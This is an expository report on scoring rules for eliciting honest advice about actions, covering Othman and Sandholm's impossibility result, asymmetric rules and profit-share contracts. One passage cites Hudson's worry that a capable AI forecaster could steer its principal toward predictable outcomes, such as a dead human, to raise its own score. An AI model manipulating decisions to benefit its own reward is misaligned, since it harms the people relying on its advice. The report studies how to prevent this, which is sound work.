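# Eliciting honest advice about actions from forecasters without a specified utility function

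## The advice problem and the terms it needs

People who must choose between actions often know less about the consequences than someone else does. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and wants experts to forecast how each would turn out. The company cannot assume that the experts will be honest, so it looks for a payment scheme that makes honesty their best strategy. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied such schemes since the 1950s, mostly for events that the forecast does not affect, such as tomorrow's weather. Honest advice about actions is harder to elicit because the forecasts influence which action the company takes, and the company then sees only that action's outcome.

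The *principal* is the person or body that chooses the action and pays for or scores the advice. The *adviser*, also called an expert, agent, predictor or forecaster, supplies the forecasts or recommendations. An adviser can be a person or an AI model used only to make predictions. The AI case is the one that interests Hudson (2024) in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

### Two actions, two outcomes

Suppose the principal can take action A or action B, and only two things can happen afterwards, a good outcome or a bad one. The adviser believes the following:

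| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| If the principal takes A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If the principal takes B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Hudson uses these numbers and credits the example to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Each row is a *conditional forecast*, which gives a probability distribution over outcomes if the principal takes a given action. If the principal takes A, nobody learns what would have happened under B, so the second row is never tested.

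A *utility function* $u$ gives each outcome a number, such that the principal prefers the action with the higher expected number. For an action $a$ with forecast $q_a$, that expected utility is

$$EU(a)=\sum_o q_a(o)\,u(o).$$

If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, A has an expected value of 0.5 and B has 0.25. If the outcomes are worth 10 and −3, the expected values are 3.5 and 0.25. The principal chooses A whenever the good outcome gets the larger number. With a third outcome, the choice can depend on the exact numbers, even if their order stays the same.

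### Scoring rules

Forget the choice for a moment and suppose that the principal is going to take A no matter what. There is then one thing to forecast and everyone will see how it comes out. A *scoring rule* is a formula $S(p,o)$ that turns a forecast $p$ and the observed outcome $o$ into a payment or score. An adviser who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects to score

$$S(p;q)=\sum_o q(o)\,S(p,o).$$

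The rule is *proper* if, whatever the belief $q$, no report has a higher expected score than $q$. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Strictness matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a flat fee of five dollars is proper but gives the adviser no reason to be accurate.

Paying the adviser the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, so that $S(p,o)=p(o)$, can reward dishonesty. An adviser who believes the good outcome has probability 0.25 expects $0.25^2+0.75^2=0.625$ from reporting that belief, but 0.75 from declaring the good outcome impossible. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also reject the continuous version of this score, "despite its intuitive appeal".

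Two rules that do work, and that keep coming back in the literature on decisions, are the logarithmic rule and the quadratic rule:

$$S_{\log}(p,o)=\log p(o),\qquad S_{\text{quad}}(p,o)=2p(o)-\sum_{o'}p(o')^2.$$

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the quadratic rule goes back to Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. (Some authors subtract 1 from it, or flip the sign so that the forecaster minimises a penalty. Neither changes the incentives.)

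To see that the quadratic rule rewards honesty, take an adviser who believes that the good outcome has probability $q$ and reports $r$. The score is $2r-r^2-(1-r)^2$ after a good outcome and $2(1-r)-r^2-(1-r)^2$ after a bad one. Weight these by $q$ and $1-q$, collect terms, and the expected score is

$$q^2+(1-q)^2-2(r-q)^2.$$

The report $r$ appears only in the last term, which penalizes departures from $q$. An adviser who believes 0.5 expects a score of 0.5 from reporting 0.5, 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.32 from reporting 0.2.

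The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, but an adviser scores minus infinity if an outcome they gave probability zero occurs. Chen and colleagues' definition allows only finite scores, so it excludes the logarithmic rule.

### The convex function behind every proper rule

Both rules are instances of one construction. McCarthy published a version of it in 1956 and Savage another in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a general and rigorous statement. Apart from a technical condition on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function $G$ such that

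$$S(p,o)=G(p)+G'(p)\cdot(\delta_o-p).$$

Here $\delta_o$ is the forecast that gives outcome $o$ probability one, and $G'(p)$ is the slope of $G$ at $p$. If $G$ has a kink at $p$, $G'(p)$ can be any subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches $G$ at $p$ and never goes above $G$. The rule is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches.

The function has a plain meaning. $G(q)$ is the expected score of an honest adviser whose belief is $q$.

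Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a short proof that proper scoring rules correspond to convex curves. For any fixed report, the expected score is an average weighted by the adviser's belief, so its graph against the belief is a straight line. Under a proper rule, an honest adviser is always on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule if each report is scored by the line that touches the curve at that report. That line lies on or below the curve everywhere, so an honest adviser's expected score is on the curve, and any other report's is on or below it. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, extend the argument well beyond forecasts, to settings such as auctions. The argument requires only that the adviser's expected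 reward be linear in whatever the adviser privately knows.

For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, $G(q)=q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 0.5 for a belief of 0.5, 0.625 for a belief of 0.25, and 1 for certainty either way. The logarithmic rule follows the same pattern, with values of −0.69, −0.56 and 0 (in natural logarithms). So an honest adviser expects a better score from forecasting B than from forecasting A, only because B is more predictable. This does no harm as long as the adviser cannot influence which action the principal takes.

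### When the action cannot change what the adviser forecasts

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the setting of the 1956 paper. A client pays a weatherman based on the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client also has a table of payoffs, where $a(i,j)$ is the payoff for taking action $i$ in weather $j$. This is the easy case because the client's actions don't affect the weather.

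In the baseline case, a farmer deciding when to harvest and a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella can buy the same forecast from the same weatherman under the same strictly proper scoring rule. He reports his belief, and each client combines it with their own utilities to choose an action. The same rule works for every principal, because the weatherman does not need to know what his clients want and they do not have to specify a utility function to pay him. He also cannot gain by pushing a client towards one action, since the rule scores his forecast the same way whatever the client does.

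The rule secures an honest report of the belief that the adviser already has. The principal's stakes matter again when the aim is to get the adviser to form a better belief. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to carry out whichever costly experiments the client would have carried out in his place. The solution was to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) had a related aim in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*. If the principal can make the honest adviser's expected score equal to what the report is worth to the principal, the adviser will produce a report only when it is worth more than it costs to produce.

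### The utility inside a scoring rule

A scoring rule has a utility function of its own, even when the principal doesn't have to specify one. Chen and Waggoner observe that forecasting for a score is a decision problem in which the possible decisions are the possible reports and the utility is the score. They also prove a converse, that every decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. Under this rule, the adviser's score is the utility obtained from the decision that would be best for someone who believes the report.

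Suppose the commuter loses 0.3 by carrying an umbrella and 1 by getting wet. The commuter should then carry it when the probability of rain is above 0.3. The matching scoring rule gives a score of −0.3 for any report above 0.3, whatever the weather. For any lower report, it gives 0 if the day is dry and −1 if it rains. A false report cannot raise the adviser's expected score, because it can at most replace the decision the adviser believes is best with another. But the rule is not strictly proper. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.5 gets the same score by reporting 0.9, because the commuter carries the umbrella either way. The function $G$ here is the larger of −0.3 and $-q$, which has two straight pieces that meet at a kink. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same method in terms of losses and notes that it works for virtually any decision problem.

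The quadratic rule is in a way more neutral than the commuter's, because it averages over commuters with different umbrella costs. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Schervish, describe proper rules for yes-or-no events as weighted mixtures of such two-choice problems, one for each ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents. The quadratic rule weights all ratios equally. If $y$ is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the commuter's loss averaged over all umbrella costs between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac12(r-y)^2+\tfrac12 y$, which is half the squared error of the report $r$ plus a term that the report cannot affect. The logarithmic rule puts much more weight on ratios near 0 and near 1.

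So the choice of rule does matter for forecasts that are honest but imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can reverse when the scorer switches from one proper rule to another, even with unlimited data. *U-Calibration* (2023) deals with forecasts for users whose utility the forecaster does not know. It proves that optimising for a single score, such as Brier's, cannot guarantee low regret for all of them, where regret is roughly what a user loses compared with relying on the long-run frequency of the event. Each user's decision problem corresponds to a proper scoring rule, so a guarantee for every user is equivalent to a guarantee under every proper rule, as *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) states explicitly. These results give an adviser who already has a belief no reason to misreport it.

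The utility in the quadratic and logarithmic rules also doesn't depend on which outcomes the principal likes. Both rules are *symmetric*, meaning that the score stays the same if you swap the labels "good" and "bad" in both the forecast and the result. Hudson insists on symmetric rules because with them the principal doesn't have to establish preferences over all outcomes.

### What "needing a utility function" can mean

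An obvious alternative to scoring accuracy is to pay the adviser in proportion to how well things turn out for the principal. Hudson objects that this "requires specifying their utility function", which is often difficult. Whether the objection holds depends on what "specifying" involves, which the two-outcome example is too simple to show.

Suppose there is also a middling outcome. A still leads to the good or the bad outcome with probability 0.5 each, but B now leads to the good outcome with probability 0.25, the middling one with 0.5 and the bad one with 0.25. If the good outcome has utility 1, the bad one 0 and the middling one $m$, then A has an expected utility of 0.5 and B has one of $0.25+0.5m$, so B is better if $m$ is above 0.5.

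A utility function is *specified in advance* if the principal writes down its value for every outcome before hearing any advice. In the example, this means fixing $m$. In a realistic case, it means assigning a number to everything that might happen, including things the principal has never thought of.

A *rating after the fact* is the principal's numerical judgement of the outcome that occurred. The principal has to choose $m$ only if the middling outcome occurs, and can examine it first. This is much easier than specifying a utility function in advance, but not trivial. The principal must do more than rank middling between good and bad, because the best action if $m=0.4$ differs from the best action if $m=0.6$. An adviser whose pay depends on the rating must also be able to predict it.

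A *ranking of forecasts* is the principal's ordering of the reported outcome distributions at the moment of choice. A principal who compares the rows for A and B and prefers B has settled only that $m$ is above 0.5. The principal in Hudson's model can rank all possible distributions, and this ranking need not come from a utility function. For example, a principal might first minimise the chance of the bad outcome and consider the other outcomes only to break ties. This principal can rank any two forecasts, but no assignment of numbers to the three outcomes reproduces the ranking.

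Anyone who chooses by comparing forecasts has to rank them somehow. A mechanism that works through forecasts therefore still requires the principal to rank them, though it can spare the principal from writing down a utility function and perhaps from giving ratings.

The discussion so far concerns the principal's utility, but the calculations above also rely on two assumptions about the adviser's. The adviser is risk-neutral, so that only the expected score counts, and cares about nothing except the score. Both assumptions remain in place until the report considers advisers with other interests. The assumption about risk is the milder one because, as Fang and colleagues point out, a principal who knows how the adviser values money can usually rescale the payments to restore the incentive for honesty.

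## Why paying for accuracy misleads when the forecast decides the action

A television network has one free slot and several shows that could fill it. It wants to know how likely each show is to draw ten million viewers, but it will learn the audience size only for the show it airs. Chen and Kash (2011) use this example in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* to introduce a problem that Othman and Sandholm (2010) first analysed.

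In Othman and Sandholm's model, one adviser reports a success probability for each action. The principal then takes the action with the highest reported probability, which is called the *max rule*. (With more than two outcomes, the principal takes the action whose reported distribution they like best.) The principal sees whether that action succeeds and pays the adviser by applying a scoring rule to the forecast for that action. The adviser knows both rules before reporting.

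### What the principal can hope for

Othman and Sandholm give a short proof that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the principal's decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the reports alone determine the action.

Suppose one adviser believes that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, while another believes the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Under the max rule, either belief, honestly reported, leads the principal to take A, so the score depends only on the report and A's outcome. Since the advisers agree about A, they expect the same score as each other from the report (0.5, 0.25), and likewise from (0.5, 0.1), under any scoring rule. They therefore can't each expect a higher score from their own honest report than from the other's, as strict properness would require.

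The argument requires only two different beliefs that lead to the same action and give that action the same success probability. Every deterministic decision rule has such a pair. With two actions, A and B, and three possible values for each success probability, there are nine possible reports. If there were no such pair, at most three reports could lead to A, one for each value of A's probability, and at most three could lead to B, leaving at least three reports with no action. Chen and Kash extend the result to many outcomes, and to decision rules that randomise among some actions while ignoring the forecasts for the rest.

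Misreporting B does the principal little harm by itself, because someone who will take A anyway has little need to know whether B would have succeeded with probability 0.25 or 0.1. So Othman and Sandholm settle for a weaker aim. A scoring rule is *quasi-strictly proper* for a decision rule if the principal ends up with the best action, the adviser is strictly rewarded for honesty about that action, and the adviser may still lie about the other actions but never gains by it.

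Othman and Sandholm's exact definition needed a small repair for ties. If both actions succeed with probability 0.5, an adviser can report 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B without losing anything, since the principal takes B and the forecast for B is honest. Chen and Kash point out that the original definition counts this as a failure, which would disqualify even the scoring rule that Othman and Sandholm constructed to meet it. The repaired definition allows such a report.

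### A lie that nobody tests

The standard scoring rules don't achieve even quasi-strict properness, which seems a modest requirement. An example is the adviser who believes 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B and is paid by the logarithmic rule. The scores below use base-10 logarithms with 1 added, which doesn't affect the incentives.

| Report for A | Report for B | Principal takes | Adviser's expected score | Chance of success |
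|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.699 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.756 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | 0.695 | 0.25 |

The first row is the honest report. In the second, which is the lie that Hudson uses to explain the result, the adviser talks A down to 0.2. The principal takes B, and the adviser expects

$$1+0.25\log_{10}0.25+0.75\log_{10}0.75\approx 0.756.$$

The adviser gains about 0.06 and the principal's chance of success halves.

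The third row shows that the adviser doesn't benefit from overstating B's prospects. The principal takes B in that case too, but the exaggerated forecast is now the one scored, so the scoring rule penalises it. The adviser understates A's prospects instead, which carries no penalty because the principal never takes A and the forecast for A is never scored.

This also makes the lie hard to catch. The adviser gave B a 0.25 probability of success, which is correct. Over a hundred such decisions, the tested forecasts would closely match the results, but the principal would have about 25 successes instead of 50. A good track record is therefore no evidence that the adviser has been honest about the actions the principal passed over.

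### Why every symmetric rule fails

Under the quadratic rule, as under the logarithmic one, B has the higher honest score, so the adviser wants B. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule. Their proof uses the convex function $G$ behind the scoring rule, where $G(p)$ is the honest adviser's expected score when the principal takes an action with success probability $p$.

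Let A succeed with probability $a$ and B with a smaller probability $b$. An adviser who reports honestly on both expects $G(a)$. If the adviser instead reports B honestly but claims that A's probability is below $b$, the principal takes B and the adviser expects $G(b)$. Honest reporting is therefore optimal only if $G(b)\le G(a)$. This must hold for every such pair of probabilities, so $G$ must never fall as success becomes more likely.

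A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so

$$G(p)=G(1-p).$$

A function that never decreases and has the same value at 0.25 and 0.75 must be flat between them. The same holds for 0.1 and 0.9, and for every other pair $p$ and $1-p$, so $G$ is flat everywhere between 0 and 1. But a rule that strictly rewards honesty about the chosen action needs a strictly convex $G$, which has no flat stretches, so the $G$ of a symmetric rule cannot meet this requirement and also never decrease.

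Under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, $G$ is lowest at 0.5 and rises on either side, so the adviser wants the principal to take the action whose success probability is farthest from 0.5. With two actions, this conflicts with the principal's interests exactly when $a+b<1$, because the worse action is then the one farther from 0.5. An adviser who believes the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.6 will report honestly, but one who believes they are 0.6 and 0.3 will not. If every available action is more likely to fail than to succeed, the adviser prefers the one most likely to fail. The danger is therefore greatest for principals who choose among long shots, such as a fund that backs speculative research.

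The principal could try to correct for some actions being easier to forecast by subtracting from each score what an honest adviser would have expected given the forecast. An honest adviser would then expect zero whichever action the principal takes and have no reason to steer, but the corrected score would no longer reward honesty. With the quadratic rule corrected this way, an adviser who believes 0.25 does best by reporting 0.375, halfway between the belief and 0.5, and expects 0.0625 instead of zero. No other correction avoids this problem, because making the adviser indifferent among actions means making $G$ flat. Any rule that strictly rewards honesty about the chosen action leaves the adviser preferring some actions to others, and the principal can only influence which ones.

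### Asymmetry is not enough

Othman and Sandholm found that the asymmetric scoring rules of the decision theorist Robert Winkler also fail. Winkler's rules move the low point of $G$ from 0.5 to a baseline that the scorer picks, such as the long-run frequency of the event, so that a forecaster earns credit for departing from the baseline in either direction. This suits judging weather forecasters in a dry region, where a forecast of 50% rain takes some skill. But $G$ still falls between zero and the baseline. If the baseline is 0.3, an adviser choosing between actions with success probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05 will still prefer the one with 0.05. To prevent this, the honest expected score has to rise all the way from 0 to 1, and Othman and Sandholm construct a rule for which it does.

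According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm showed that a deterministic decision rule can have a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule only if it switches between actions where their success probabilities are equal. For example, suppose show B costs more to make, so the network will air it only if its probability of success is at least 0.1 higher than A's. Where the network switches, the adviser must be indifferent between the two shows, or the adviser could gain by tipping the choice. That means $G(0.5)=G(0.6)$ and, by the same reasoning, $G(0.6)=G(0.7)$, but a strictly convex function cannot take the same value at three points.

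This obstacle depends on scoring all actions by the same formula. Chen and Kash allow the payment to depend on which action the principal took, so the network could use a different formula for each show. For example, if the expected score for an honest forecast were $(p+0.1)^2$ for A and $p^2$ for B, the adviser would prefer the show that the network's own rule selects. But the network would then have put its view of how much the cheaper show is worth, the extra 0.1, into the payment formula.

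### More than two outcomes

With more outcomes, the gap between the adviser's interest and the principal's can be much wider. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a simpler arrangement in which the adviser recommends one action and forecasts only its outcome, and the principal follows the recommendation. The best action leads to one of $m$ outcomes, all equally likely. Another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast for the best action scores

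$$\frac{2}{m}-m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}=\frac{1}{m},$$

and an honest forecast for the bad action scores $2-1=1$. With ten outcomes, the adviser expects 0.1 for good advice and 1 for bad advice. Under the logarithmic rule the gap is $\log m$, which grows without limit as $m$ does.

In this case the adviser doesn't have to state any false probabilities, because nobody asks about the actions the adviser doesn't recommend. The adviser's only false statement is that the bad action is the best one.

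The gap depends partly on how finely the principal describes the outcomes. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely results, nine profitable and one ruinous, and the bad action always leads to ruin. If the principal groups the nine profitable results as "profit", the honest score for the best action rises from 0.1 to $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, but the bad action still scores 1. Even if the best action were certain to make a profit, it would also score 1, the same as the bad action.

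The proof for two outcomes extends to any number. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) shows that under a symmetric proper rule, $G$ stays the same when the probabilities are shuffled among the outcomes. If one action has a 0.7 chance of a good outcome, 0.2 of a middling one and 0.1 of a bad one, and another has the chances of good and bad reversed, the adviser expects the same score from both. A principal who prefers good outcomes to bad ones prefers the first action. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment reliably gets the adviser to recommend the principal's favourite action only if the honest expected score ranks outcome distributions as the principal does, so a symmetric rule fails for this principal.

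Shuffling also explains why the evenly spread action did so badly in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example. Averaging any forecast over all the ways of shuffling its probabilities gives every outcome the same probability. Since $G$ is convex, its value at this average cannot exceed its value at the original forecast. So under every symmetric proper rule, an action that could lead to any outcome with equal probability gives the adviser the lowest expected score for an honest report. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the general tendency as a higher expected score for distributions with lower entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For the logarithmic rule, the honest expected score equals minus the entropy.

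### Predictability as a preference

Once the adviser influences the principal's choice, a symmetric rule gives the adviser an incentive to steer the principal toward actions with predictable outcomes. The rule therefore favors some actions over others, even though it doesn't depend on which outcomes are good.

Chen and Kash's results make this precise. They show how to build a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule for any principal who ranks actions by a strictly convex function of their forecasts. One of their examples, which they call strange, is a principal who always takes the action whose success probability is farthest from 0.5. The function they use for it is $(p-0.5)^2$. For the quadratic rule,

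$$G(p)=p^2+(1-p)^2=2(p-0.5)^2+0.5,$$

which ranks actions in the same way. The quadratic rule would thus secure honest advice for a principal who wanted predictability and didn't care about success. Hardly anyone is such a principal.

Hudson's interest in the problem comes from *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. An inflation forecast, for example, affects what consumers do, and therefore inflation itself. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. This removes the original problem but lets the adviser influence which action they take. Hudson worries about highly capable AI models as advisers, and Hudson's worst case rests on the fact that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

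The impossibility result still stands, and recent work on paid advice from language models accepts it. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calls it "a known boundary" and lists ways around it, including choosing at random with every action having some chance of being chosen, scoring the adviser against a proxy for the outcome, and having several advisers compete for a zero-sum score. Each changes the set-up in which Othman and Sandholm proved their result. A principal who has one adviser, won't randomise, and can pay only on the outcome of the chosen action must instead give up symmetry and let the payment depend partly on their own preferences.

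With two outcomes, the principal can design the payment without assigning numerical utilities. The payment only has to reflect which outcome is good, so that the expected score from an honest report rises with that outcome's probability.

With a third outcome, knowing how the principal ranks the outcomes is no longer enough to design the payment. In the earlier case, B leads to a middling outcome half the time and is the better action if that outcome's utility $m$ is above 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts have expected scores of 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the adviser favours A whatever $m$ is. That suits a principal for whom $m$ is 0.1, but not one for whom it is 0.9. Both principals rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the first needs the honest expected score to be higher for A and the second needs it to be higher for B, so no single payment rule, symmetric or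 not, can serve both.

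## Paying one adviser according to the principal's result

One payment rule can suit principals who value the middling outcome differently if the payment depends on how much the outcome was worth to the principal. The simplest such payment is a share of the proceeds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company choosing between solar and wind offer one expert a percentage of the realised profit and ask which of the two to build.

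### A share of the result

Suppose the principal follows the adviser's recommendation, assigns the resulting outcome $o$ a utility of $y=u(o)$, and pays the adviser $cy$ for some positive number $c$. An adviser who recommends action $a$ then expects to be paid $c\cdot EU(a)$, so the best recommendation for the adviser is also the best one for the principal.

In the three-outcome example, A has an expected utility of 0.5 and B has one of $0.25+0.5m$, where $m$ is the utility of the middling outcome. With a share of one tenth, the adviser expects 0.05 from recommending A. Recommending B yields an expected 0.03 if $m$ is 0.1 and 0.07 if $m$ is 0.9. Under the same contract, the adviser therefore recommends A to a principal with $m=0.1$ and B to one with $m=0.9$.

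Before hearing the advice, the principal has to fix only $c$. Afterwards the principal has to rate one outcome, the one that occurred. The adviser has to anticipate the rating, and one who misjudges $m$ may recommend the wrong action. Mere uncertainty about $m$ does less damage. An adviser who thinks the principal is equally likely to rate the middling outcome at 0.4 or 0.8 will treat it as worth 0.6, because the payment is proportional to the rating. (The theory takes for granted that the principal rates honestly, although a lower rating would save money.)

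It matters that the adviser's pay is proportional to the principal's utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that an adviser whose pay is proportional to $e^{u}$ will sometimes recommend a risky action over a better safe one. For example, suppose the safe action gives a utility of 1 for certain and the risky one gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The risky action has an expected utility of only 0.9, but the adviser expects to be paid about 3.5 for it and 2.7 for the safe one. Pay proportional to the square root of utility can instead lead the adviser to recommend a safe action over a better risky one. If the risky action gives 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, its expected utility is 1.1, but the adviser expects to be paid 0.74 for it and 1 for the safe action.

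A share can also leave the adviser owing money, since utilities can be negative. An adviser who studies the options and finds them all bad may want to withdraw, and the law may limit what the principal can collect. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this problem doesn't arise if the principal can always choose an option with a utility of zero. Otherwise the principal can add a fixed fee large enough to cover the worst loss. The fee doesn't affect the recommendation, because the adviser gets it whatever happens.

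If the adviser already knows which action is best, any positive share of the profit is enough to elicit honest advice. The size of the share matters when the adviser has to pay for research. Suppose the research would raise the principal's expected profit from 0 to 100. An adviser with a 10% share will do it only if it costs less than 10. If it costs 11, the research isn't done and a net gain of 89 is lost. An adviser with a 90% share will do it if it costs less than 90, but if it costs almost nothing, the principal gives away 90 when a much smaller share would have been enough. A 50% share limits the loss to 50 in both cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other contract gives a better worst-case guarantee to a principal who does not know what the adviser could find out or at what cost. A principal who knows that research is cheap can offer much less than half.

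### Adding a forecast when there are two outcomes

An adviser paid only a share of the principal's result gets the same pay whatever they forecast. The principal may still want an honest forecast, for instance to plan for the likely effects of the decision, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The obvious solution is to add a quadratic score to the share, which works with two outcomes if the share is large enough.

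Under the quadratic rule alone, the honest expected score for an action with success probability $p$ is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which falls until $p$ reaches 0.5. Now add a bonus $b$ for success. The honest expected score becomes

$$p^2+(1-p)^2+bp,$$

and its slope is $4p-2+b$. A bonus of 1 is too small, because the score still falls between 0 and 0.25. An adviser choosing between actions with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02 expects 0.88 from the better one and 0.98 from the worse. With a bonus of 2, the expected score is $1+2p^2$, which rises all the way from 0 to 1.

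Subtracting 1 from this payment and halving it gives the asymmetric rule that Othman and Sandholm constructed. For a reported success probability $r$, the principal pays

$$1-(1-r)^2\ \text{ after a success},\qquad -r^2\ \text{ after a failure}.$$

An adviser who believes the success probability is $p$ expects

$$p\,(2r-r^2)-(1-p)\,r^2=2pr-r^2=p^2-(r-p)^2.$$

The last term penalises a false report about the chosen action, and an honest one earns $p^2$, which is larger for better actions. Here are some possible reports from an adviser who believes that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, when the principal uses the max rule:

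| Report for A | Report for B | Principal takes | Adviser's expected payment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | A | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.005 | 0.25 |

Lowering the report for A to 0.2, which was profitable under the logarithmic rule, here reduces the adviser's expected payment by three quarters. The adviser could still report 0.1 for B instead of 0.25 without losing anything, so the rule is quasi-strictly proper rather than strictly proper.

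The incentive is weak when every option is unlikely to succeed. If a fund is choosing between projects with success probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, its adviser's expected payment is 0.0016 for the better project and 0.0004 for the worse. The fund can strengthen the incentive by adding a fixed share $c$ of the result, which makes the honest expected payment $p^2+cp$. This is still increasing and strictly convex in $p$, so the adviser remains honest about both the choice and the forecast.

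All that the principal has to supply is which of the two outcomes counts as success.

### Why more outcomes leave only the expected utility

With three or more outcomes, no bonus is large enough to make the quadratic rule safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a more general result for their arrangement, in which the adviser forecasts only the outcome of the recommended action. They call the payment formula a decision scoring rule, which is proper if the adviser can do no better than recommend the action with the highest expected utility and forecast its outcome honestly. They show that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but about nothing else in the forecast.

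The first of the argument's two steps shows that a proper rule must give an honest adviser the same expected payment for any two actions with the same expected utility. Suppose instead that actions C and D have the same expected utility, but an honest adviser expects a higher payment for recommending C, perhaps because its outcome is more predictable. Now make D slightly better by moving a little probability from the worst outcome to the best. The principal should prefer D. But the honest expected payment is a convex function of the forecast, so it has no jumps except possibly at the edges of its domain. If the improvement is small enough, the adviser still expects more from C and will recommend it, so the rule is not proper.

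The next step shows that some false forecasts cost the adviser nothing. Let the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and consider these distributions:

| | Utility 0 | Utility 0.5 | Utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adviser believes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| What the adviser reports | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A distribution used in the proof | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

All three distributions have an expected utility of 0.5, so an honest adviser who believed any one of them would expect the same payment, $K$. The reported distribution is a mixture of the other two, with a weight of one quarter on the first row and three quarters on the last. An adviser who believed the reported distribution would expect $K$ from reporting it, and this is the same weighted average of the report's expected payments under the other two distributions. Neither of those payments can exceed $K$, since otherwise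 a false report would beat an honest one. Their weighted average is $K$, so both must equal $K$. An adviser with the beliefs in the first row therefore loses nothing by reporting the second.

In this example, the adviser tells the principal that the worst outcome has a probability of 0.4 but believes it is 0.25. No proper rule can penalise this, and a rule that penalised it would sometimes produce a bad recommendation. A proper rule can still penalise a forecast that gives zero probability to something the adviser thinks possible. The problem doesn't arise with two outcomes, because the expected utility determines the probability of success.

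The proof assumes that the payment is a single number. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that if the adviser also cared about a second kind of reward, but only when options tied on the first, the principal could use the second to score the whole forecast. Real advisers seem unlikely to have such preferences.

The same reasoning fixes how the payment depends on the outcome. Take any report with an expected utility of 0.5. The adviser must expect the same payment from it whether the action leads to a utility of 0.5 for certain or to 0 and 1 with equal probability. The payment after a utility of 0.5 must therefore be the average of the payments after 0 and 1. Similar comparisons apply to every other level of utility, so for each report the payment is a straight line in the rating. If $\hat\mu$ is the reported expected utility, the payment has the form

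$$s(\hat\mu,y)=f(\hat\mu)\,y-g(\hat\mu).$$

The slope $f(\hat\mu)$ cannot be negative, or the adviser would want the principal to do badly.

### Selling shares at rising prices

Under this formula, reporting $\hat\mu$ amounts to buying $f(\hat\mu)$ shares in the principal's project at a total price of $g(\hat\mu)$. Each share pays one unit of money for each unit of utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to selling shares in this way, at a marginal price that never falls as the adviser buys more.

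The formula can also be written with a convex function, as for ordinary scoring rules, because the adviser's expected payment is linear in the true expected utility. This is the condition in Frongillo and Kash's general theorem. If $G$ is convex and never decreases, the payment is

$$s(\hat\mu,y)=G(\hat\mu)+G'(\hat\mu)\,(y-\hat\mu),$$

and $G'(\hat\mu)$ is the number of shares. The simplest example is $G(\mu)=\mu^2/2$, which gives a payment of $\hat\mu y-\hat\mu^2/2$. Doubling this gives $2\hat\mu y-\hat\mu^2$. If the only possible ratings are 0 and 1, that is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule.

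Suppose a company's utility is its profit in millions of dollars. Project A has an even chance of making $10 million or nothing, and project B will certainly make $3 million. The company sells its adviser shares that each pay $1,000 per million of profit. The price of the next share, in thousands of dollars, equals the number of shares already bought, and the adviser can buy fractions of a share. An adviser who recommends A thinks each share is worth $5,000, so they buy until the price reaches $5,000, which takes five shares and costs $12,500 in total.

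| Recommendation | Reported expected profit (millions) | Shares | Total price | Expected value of shares | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | $12,500 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| A | 7 | 7 | $24,500 | $35,000 | $10,500 |
| A | 3 | 3 | $4,500 | $15,000 | $10,500 |
| B | 3 | 3 | $4,500 | $9,000 | $4,500 |

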